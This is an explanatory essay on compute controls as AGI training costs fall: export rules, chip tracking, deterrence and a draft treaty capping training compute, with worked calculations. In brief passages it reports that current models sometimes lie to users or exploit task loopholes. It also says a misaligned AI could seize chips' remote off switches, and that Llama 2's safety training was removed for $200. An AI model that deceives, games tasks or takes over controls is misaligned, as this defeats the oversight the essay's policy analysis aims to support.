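# Compute controls and nonproliferation regimes as the cost of training AGI falls

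## What compute controls are and why falling training costs threaten them

Compute controls are rules that govern artificial intelligence through the computer chips it depends on. They range from export rules that keep advanced chips out of certain countries to proposals for a treaty limiting how large a model anyone may train. Much of the interest in them comes from concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, an AI much better than people at nearly all of them. If building such systems takes a very large stock of chips, then whoever controls the chips can influence who builds them and when. But the computing needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling, which threatens to weaken that influence.

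### Training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mass of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce those errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

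For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act uses a model of this size as an example and gives the same figure, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

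Many larger models send each token through only part of the network, and N is then the number of parameters in that part. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model that has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 130 times the Commission's example.

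These estimates cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a general body of data. They leave out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, and some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. There is no agreed standard for what to include. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model. The choice matters for any rule that sets a numerical limit, because a developer who faces a limit on pre-training alone can move effort into the later stages.

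Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines provide for both methods. In another example that PPC Land reports, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 490 trillion useful operations per second for each chip. At that rate, a run the size of V4-Pro's would take 10,000 H100s a little over three weeks.

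Ten thousand chips is a big purchase for a company but a tiny part of the world's stock. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, a common measure of hardware by the number of H100 chips that would match it. A run like V4-Pro's would use less than 0.1% of that stock for a month.

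### Why chips are the natural point of control

A developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, and a government could try to restrict any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares them and concludes that compute is the easiest to govern, for four reasons. Large training runs are detectable, because they take thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, while anyone who has seen an algorithm or holds a copy of a data set can pass it on for free. Inspectors can also count chips, and very few firms can make them.

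Proposals for control rely heavily on that last property, which is present at nearly every step of production. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Most of them do not manufacture their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes. Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme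 ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology it describes as "unique to ASML" in *EUV lithography systems*. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access cannot quickly build its own.

Some of these steps are better targets for regulation than others, because AI uses most of their output. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the other advanced processors went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A restriction on memory therefore affects almost only AI, while a restriction on advanced processors would also affect much of the electronics industry. The United States has already restricted memory sales to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers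 in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, before new American export controls effectively closed that market.

Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A regulator who could monitor the data centres of these five American companies would therefore be able to monitor most of the world's AI compute.

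The key firms in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so lasting controls need all four governments to cooperate, and Huawei, a Chinese company, is outside their reach. Restricted equipment may also get through. In June 2026 the Trump administration suspected that one of ASML's EUV machines had ended up in China, which the company says is impossible, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). Some dangerous systems also need little compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of specialised military AI, and they propose exempting small-scale computing from the controls, partly to protect privacy. Compute controls are suited to general-purpose models that take a great deal of hardware to train, and will become less useful if dangerous models no longer need that much.

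### Two costs that move in opposite directions

People who say AI is getting more expensive and people who say it is getting cheaper are usually both right, because they mean different costs.

One is the cost of training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. This cost has been rising steeply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. The amount of computing a dollar could buy also grew each year, but by far less than fourfold, so each new generation of models cost more to train.

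The other is the fixed-capability cost, which is the cost of training a model to a stated level of capability at a given date. This cost falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories. Training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost falls because chips improve, so a dollar buys more FLOP, and because methods and data improve, so the same result takes fewer FLOP. The second effect is called algorithmic progress. The two effects multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as many FLOP and better methods halve the FLOP required, the cost drops to a quarter.

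Language models show the same pattern. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model that DeepSeek released later in 2026. Before any fine-tuning, this model roughly equals V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5 to 10% better on tests that the company had held back. It trained on more data, 45 trillion tokens, but activates at most 16 billion parameters per token. With N = 16 billion, the formula gives about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half what V4-Pro needed. DeepSeek also published the trained parameters, making this an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify without training anything.

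Falling training costs do not by themselves help small developers overtake large ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets. The leaders therefore tend to stay ahead and reach each new capability first.

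A company selling AI services may only need to stay ahead of its competitors, but AGI is a level of capability that later developers can also reach. The first developer to build it will probably do so at the frontier, at enormous expense. After that, the cost of building another AGI is a fixed-capability cost, which falls over time. A regime that keeps the United States two years ahead of China may fully achieve that goal and still do nothing to stop a fiftieth group from building AGI.

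### The instruments

Four kinds of control recur in the debate:

- Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad, in this case AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- Chip tracking means keeping records, or running technical checks, of who holds AI chips and where they are.
- Licensing of training runs would oblige developers to get permission before they start a run above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or hardware above which a rule applies.
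- An international cap would forbid runs above some size in every country that signed up to it.

Export controls, as the United States has used them, form a denial regime, in which one state or bloc withholds a technology from named rivals while continuing to develop it. A cap belongs to a universal regime, which binds every party, including the leading states. Tracking and licensing can serve either. The thresholds that governments have adopted so far are less strict than a licence requirement. The EU's threshold triggers duties such as evaluating a model and reporting incidents. An American threshold from 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but it was revoked after the change of president.

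### The proliferation argument and the reply to it

According to the proliferation argument, if the fixed-capability cost of building AGI keeps falling, more groups will eventually be able to build it than any government can supervise. Sooner or later, one of them will build an unsafe AGI, perhaps one that nobody can bring back under control. Only a powerful AI could find and stop every such project in time. The argument concludes that someone must eventually build a powerful, aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what its makers intend, and use it to stop the others.

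Some researchers who study compute support the first half of this argument. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect dangerous capabilities to spread even if the leading companies never share their models. They describe a critical period between when a leader discovers such a capability and when many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. But their recommendations are more modest than the argument's conclusion that an aligned AI has to do the stopping. They want governments to use the period to prepare defences, with help from the leaders' more advanced models, and in some cases to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

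The regulatory counterargument, which builds on that last suggestion, is that cheap training is of no use to a group that cannot get the chips. If export controls, tracking, licences or a cap keep large amounts of AI hardware in a few known places, then only a few projects can build AGI however efficient the methods become, and ordinary inspectors can watch them without the help of an aligned superintelligence. Those projects could still make something unsafe, so the counterargument also depends on governments supervising them properly, but that is a far smaller job than supervising everyone.

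The weakness of compute controls is that they have to tighten as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI takes 10²⁶ FLOP with present methods and that a treaty forbids runs above 10²⁵, which leaves a tenfold margin. Once algorithmic progress cuts the requirement by a factor of ten, the margin is gone. The parties must lower the limit to 10²⁴ to restore it, then to 10²³ after another factor of ten. At the rate per chip in the Commission's example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies 10,000 H100s for 24 days, in a building that inspectors would find hard to miss. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes 100 H100s for the same 24 days, and those fit in a room. The lower limit would also affect many universities and mid-sized companies, so the controls become more intrusive as they become harder to enforce. Better chips add to the problem because a run of the same size needs fewer of them.

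Compute controls may still work as training costs fall. How much they can achieve depends on which actors they must stop, from doing what, and for how many years. A control that lasts fifteen years would be more than enough to get through a dangerous decade, but it would not prevent AGI for good. Holding back one rival government that has its own chip industry is a different task from holding back every well-funded company in the world. Stopping a group from training an AGI is also different from stopping it from running a copy of one that somebody else has trained.

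## The case that chip controls can keep AGI in few hands

The best-known statement of this position is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks founded the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They want governments to handle advanced AI much as they handle weapons of mass destruction. Their strategy has three pillars: deterrence to restrain rival great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, meaning steps that strengthen a state's own economy and armed forces, such as making AI chips at home. CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, has urged the US government to base its AI policy on the same three pillars.

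The paper opposes a crash programme by the United States to build superintelligence first, because rivals would notice the data centres and sabotage them. It would rather keep AGI among a small number of powerful states than let one state win, with each able to see and disrupt what the others are doing. Inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies would then do the policing, which in the proliferation argument is the job of an aligned AI.

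### What nonproliferation would involve

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the first part of the pillar compute security, which means knowing reliably where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from supplying them to rogue actors. Export licences already let a government refuse a buyer, but a licence reveals little about what happens to a chip after delivery. They therefore propose monitoring shipments, keeping detailed records of who owns each chip and sending inspectors into data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would run around the clock. Exporters who broke the rules would face larger penalties. Officials would also verify that obsolete or broken chips had gone out of service, since an owner could otherwise report a working chip as scrap and sell it.

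Chips could do some of this work themselves. The authors want chips to support checks on their location, and think some such features need only an update to the chip's built-in software, not an expensive redesign. Sastry and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a secure processor on each chip holds a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time. If the licence lapses, the chip slows down or stops. They also describe chips that exchange data quickly within an approved group but slowly with anything outside it. The owner of a small group could still do useful work, but could not join thousands of chips into a cluster for training a large model. Both ideas carry a serious risk, because a hacker or a misaligned AI might take over the off switch. Sastry and colleagues would therefore consider remote shutdown only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

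Information security is the second part of the proposal. A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored in a set of files. A thief who copies those files gets the result of an enormous training run without doing any training, so even perfect control of chips would achieve little if the weights leaked. Under the proposal, developers would protect weights against terrorists, criminals and their own employees, which corresponds to the third or fourth level on the five-level scale that security specialists use. The fifth level is protection against the best foreign intelligence services, which the proposal describes as both much harder and less urgent.

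The remaining part is safeguards in the models. AI companies would detect and block malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for the sequences of known pathogens and refuse the dangerous ones. Governments would give AI companies incentives to do this. These safeguards apply to people who have neither chips nor stolen weights but can open an account with an AI company.

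These safeguards depend heavily on information security. Sastry and colleagues recount that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 Chat after investing in safety testing, and researchers then removed its safety training with $200 and a single chip. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. A developer can maintain safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on a copy that someone else controls. The pillar is therefore hard to reconcile with releasing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

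### The comparison with fissile material

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to fissile material and to the ingredients of chemical weapons, because all three are physical inputs that governments can restrict even if the knowledge of how to use them spreads. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible, is hard to produce, and states have decades of experience in accounting for it.

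Sastry and colleagues work out the nuclear comparison in more detail. They point out that a chip is strictly more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because it is where the processing happens and data is what it processes. Their version matches up as follows:

| Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Enriching uranium | Training a model |
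| Low or high enrichment | Model below or above some level of capability |
| Serial numbers, inspections and records of material | Chip identifiers, data-centre inspections and a chip registry |

They find the comparison encouraging because compute can be detected, withheld and measured. Large clusters are detectable because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, though a determined state might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Access to chips is also easier to restrict than access to an algorithm. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, but whoever holds a chip can disconnect it to shut out an unwanted user. Officials can also count chips and judge their quality by their speed, memory and bandwidth.

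AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because its supply is more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls a list of goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an AI chip have only one. The number of items to track is also manageable. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share has grown a great deal since, but a registry of AI chips would still leave out nearly every phone, car and laptop.

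The best historical evidence for this position is the nuclear record. Few states have acquired nuclear weapons, and no terrorist has used one in the roughly eighty years since their invention. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the control regime, but note that North Korea built its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. They also list reasons why chips are harder to control than nuclear material. Chips emit no radiation that border guards could detect. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's intentions are harder to infer. Copied model weights are also a finished product, whereas a bomb design is of limited use without the nuclear material.

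The falling cost of training creates another difference, which may matter most in the long run. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb depends largely on physics. Arms controllers use it to calculate a "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could produce enough for one weapon, and how that time would change if the state installed more centrifuges. The equivalent for AI would be the shortest time in which the owner of a given stock of chips could train a dangerous model. That time shrinks whenever training methods improve, even if the owner never acquires another chip. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still find that a stock they had considered harmless was now large enough to train a dangerous model.

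### Terrorists and great powers

The nonproliferation pillar is aimed at terrorists and rogue states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think keeping chips from powerful states is also worth considering, but they concentrate on actors that nobody can reliably deter. A terrorist group has much less to lose than a great power with cities, industries and data centres, so the safest course is to deny it the means. They accept security that would stop a terrorist but perhaps not a great power's intelligence service, because deterrence would still apply to a superpower that stole a model.

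This narrow aim also makes cooperation easier. The paper compares tracking chips to tracking fissile material. The United States has long wanted Russia to keep track of its fissile material, because any that Russia loses could end up with someone worse. Every major state has a similar reason to want the others to keep track of their chips. Tracking would not require any of them to trust a rival or stop building AI, so it is much easier to accept than a treaty limiting everyone's training.

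This argument seems strong for records that each government keeps on chips in its own territory. China loses little by recording which Chinese companies hold large clusters. The argument is weaker when a chip reports its location to a foreign government. American officials could use that information to stop a terrorist or to enforce export controls on advanced chips, and a Chinese buyer has good reason to suspect they would use it to enforce the controls.

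Deterrence has to deal with the great powers, and the proposed form of it is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would threaten to sabotage the project, first through covert operations and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, perhaps through physical attacks on the data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics and argues that such threats should be triggered by "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AIs build their successors. This research could give one state overwhelming power or produce a superintelligence that no state controls.

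Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues object that the threat may not deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can help even against a state that carries on. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research, and threats tied to the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to slow a rival and make it more careful, but it gives less assurance that the rival will stop.

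The proliferation argument is most concerned with actors that fall between terrorists and great powers, such as well-funded companies in friendly countries. Compute security is supposed to direct chips to legitimate actors for legitimate purposes, and such a company would normally qualify, but it could still build an unsafe AGI through carelessness. Deterrence gives its government a reason to restrain it, since other states might sabotage a project that frightened them. But the government would need a domestic regulator to track what the company was doing with its chips as well as where they were. This is demanding but feasible with a handful of such companies. As costs fall and more companies can afford to attempt AGI, it comes to resemble the general supervision that chip controls were supposed to make unnecessary.

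### Why efficiency may favour the largest owners

Some analysts think falling training costs strengthen the position of whoever has the most chips. Egan (2025) makes this argument in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Egan cites 2024 research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, and accepts that this will probably spread capabilities at every level. But frontier models keep requiring more compute. A chart in the report covering 2022 to 2032 shows the cost of a frontier model rising from $50 million to $50 billion, in five- or sixfold steps, while the cost of matching any earlier model falls.

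The country with the most compute can train the most advanced models and run them at the largest scale. It can also run the most experiments, which researchers use to find more efficient methods. Egan expects these advantages to reinforce one another, so that the leader's efficiency gains help it make further ones. This suggests that the largest owners of compute will discover many of the improvements in methods, as well as getting more from their large budgets when methods improve. If they keep those discoveries secret, outsiders will have higher training costs than the leaders.

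DeepSeek's experience supports parts of this argument and undermines others. DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and R1 performed about as well. Many people concluded that American chip controls had failed. Egan replies that it always costs less to repeat an advance than to make it first, and quotes the complaint of DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money. So the controls did constrain DeepSeek. But Egan also reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek had drawn on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's outputs or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. If secrets leak this easily, they will not keep outsiders' costs high for long.

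A four-month lead does little to keep AGI in few hands, because AGI is a fixed level of capability that followers also reach. Egan's argument is mainly about staying ahead, so it bears on the spread of AGI only if the leaders use their lead for something that still protects everyone once others catch up.

High demand for chips supports the position more directly. According to CNAS (2026), more efficient models have not reduced total demand for compute, because developers keep training larger models and the number of users keeps growing. American AI companies cannot get as many chips as they want. While the shortage lasts, a rogue buyer has to compete for chips with some of the richest companies in the world, and a large order from an unknown customer should attract attention.

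### How much time the position needs

The main advocates of this position claim only a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold off destabilising superintelligence projects "for some years", until states can move to a verifiable regime. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows that humanity might one day choose to attempt an intelligence recursion, if it does so in a controlled setting with extensive preparation. Sastry and colleagues, who set out options without endorsing a particular policy, suggest that compute controls may determine when and to whom a capability becomes available, but not whether it does.

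Those who want democracies to lead in AI are no more confident that an advantage would last. Egan warns that the American lead may be short-lived. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see only a "narrow window" for democracies to pull ahead through AI infrastructure.

The executive summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* does not mention falling training costs, and neither does Hendrycks and Khoja's long reply to critics. Their case for nonproliferation rests on present conditions, in which frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Sabotage depends on these conditions as much as chip tracking does. If a much smaller site were enough to train a superintelligence, rivals would have trouble finding it, and both sabotage and chip tracking would become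 less effective.

According to Sastry and colleagues, controls work best when a capability takes a lot of compute, each unit of compute is expensive and the work has to happen in a large data centre. They expect all three conditions to weaken slowly, but are unsure how long the trends will last.

A rough calculation gives a sense of what tracking can buy. Suppose that AGI initially takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and that a rogue group can gather 1,000 H100s unnoticed and run them for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds). At the 490 trillion useful operations per second in the European Commission's example, the group has

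1,000 × (4.9 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The requirement has to fall about 240-fold before the group can train an AGI. That takes nearly eight halvings, or a little over five years if each takes eight months. If better tracking limits the group to 100 chips, the requirement must fall by another factor of ten, which adds a little over two years. If methods improve twice as fast, these periods are half as long, and better chips would shorten them further. The starting figure of 10²⁷ is only an assumption, but whatever its value, each tenfold improvement in tracking adds the same fixed period, and gets harder to achieve as inspectors have to detect smaller numbers of chips.

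A few years could be very valuable if governments use them to set up something more durable. For the great powers, Hendrycks and Khoja envision a verified agreement that grows out of deterrence. Terrorists will not join an agreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue for denying them chips because threats do not work on them. Once a dangerous model needs so little hardware that a terrorist group can hide it, verification between states will not stop the group. Sastry and colleagues conclude that society must use the large, governable stocks of compute to develop defences before that point.

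## The case for an international cap on AI training

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let the great powers keep building advanced AI and aim chip controls mainly at terrorists and rogue states. Supporters of an international cap think this leaves the main danger in place. They argue that if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a careful democratic government that builds one is nearly as dangerous as a careless company, so a regime will fail unless it binds the leading countries too.

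The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

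### Why the cap has to cover everyone

The case starts from a pessimistic view of alignment. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its parameters. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems too capable for people to correct. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant.

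Scher and colleagues reject licensing as the main safeguard because a licensing authority can approve safe designs only if somebody knows what a safe design looks like, and they think neither regulators nor standards bodies do. They also question some AI companies' hope that early AGIs will solve alignment for them, since an early AGI may not be capable enough and a more capable one may not be trustworthy.

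They also think a partial halt would gain little time. They estimated in 2025 that a US-only pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues therefore accept much of the proliferation argument, including that a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. But they reject its conclusion because it relies on an aligned AI to stop the other projects, and they think nobody can yet build one. Under their plan, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to stop those projects instead.

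### The limits on training

The signatories would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

The ban is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro took nearly ten times the limit, by the 6ND formula, and even the smaller V4.1-Flash took more than four times the limit. The European Commission's example model, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, would be legal but monitored.

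Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, and because they wanted a margin for better methods. They would rather limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they use compute as a measurable substitute.

Advocates of a cap cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground, as a precedent. The comparison has the same weakness as the one between chips and enriched uranium. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a better model every year, while the destructive power of a 150-kiloton bomb hasn't changed since 1974.

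A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques from an approved list. During the run, an international technical body could examine copies of the model and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities. The same body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

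The limits cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights of many were public, and no treaty could recall those copies. A separate rule for existing models would therefore ban further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, to stop people from improving them substantially.

### How the training and hardware limits fit together

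Governments cannot enforce a limit on training runs if they do not know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

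A worked example shows why 16 chips go with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that doubles its speed compared with the 16-bit format. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a developer gets 40% of the maximum. The cluster's speed is then

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 1.27 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

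and the time it needs to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (1.27 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 2.5 years.

The largest cluster that anyone could keep without inspection would thus need two and a half years to complete a forbidden run. In a year it could reach about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 40% of the limit. But it could reach 10²² FLOP in nine days, so its owner could secretly do a medium-sized run that should have been monitored.

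An owner might try to evade the rule by splitting a large stock of chips into groups of 16. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections, or work together on the same job. That makes this evasion illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

Larger clusters are much faster, so Scher and colleagues would have governments register them first. Their timetable assumes that developers get 50% of the maximum speed, which shortens the 2.5 years to two:

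| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |

Under the timetable, governments would register clusters of each size at about the time they could first complete a forbidden run. The treaty text is more ambitious, giving states only 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster.

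Mid-sized clusters look the most worrying. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet a hidden cluster of 100 chips could complete a forbidden training run in four months.

Owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. A large data centre could stay where it is, under inspection. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Each facility would report its stock of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

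Most of these chips could keep running existing models for customers. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would block training but leave a chatbot working. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its chips.

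### Why the plan restricts research

Under a cap on compute, developers can still make better use of the compute they are allowed. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the FLOP needed for a given capability fall about threefold each year. To give the same assurance about capability, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to do so. They conclude that governments have to restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

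Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the compute required about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at once. A regulator could lower the limits on a schedule to match a steady trend, but would have little warning of a jump like this. A different approach to AI might also need so little hardware that chip limits would hardly affect it.

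Four kinds of work would be restricted:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs
- decentralised training, which could take place outside the monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

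This extends nonproliferation from objects to knowledge, which is normally much harder to control. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, a rule known as "born secret". American courts have never settled whether the rule violates freedom of speech. In another precedent, an international centre in the 1990s gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also cite American export rules that held back cryptography until 1996. That example is less encouraging, because Sastry and colleagues use the RSA encryption algorithm to show how hard algorithms are to restrict.

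The small number of experts makes the task easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. Inspectors could also check declared training runs against the list of approved techniques, and would know from an unfamiliar method that somebody had done forbidden research.

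These measures seem likely to work best against large teams, which need many people and a lot of hardware for their experiments. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers exploring a different approach on ordinary computers would be harder to catch. Such a group might also produce the kind of jump that would most damage the agreement.

AI systems that do research create a newer difficulty. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably could not contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive.

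In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Inspectors enforcing a treaty today would therefore need to know what work the permitted models were doing in the permitted data centres, which they could not learn by interviewing 5,000 people.

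### Who could change the limits

An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so either country could block a lasting change to the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. If the two governments disagree, the limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP while methods improve, which slowly weakens the agreement. The plan therefore depends even more on the research restrictions, because slowing the improvement of methods reduces how often the two governments have to agree on a lower limit.

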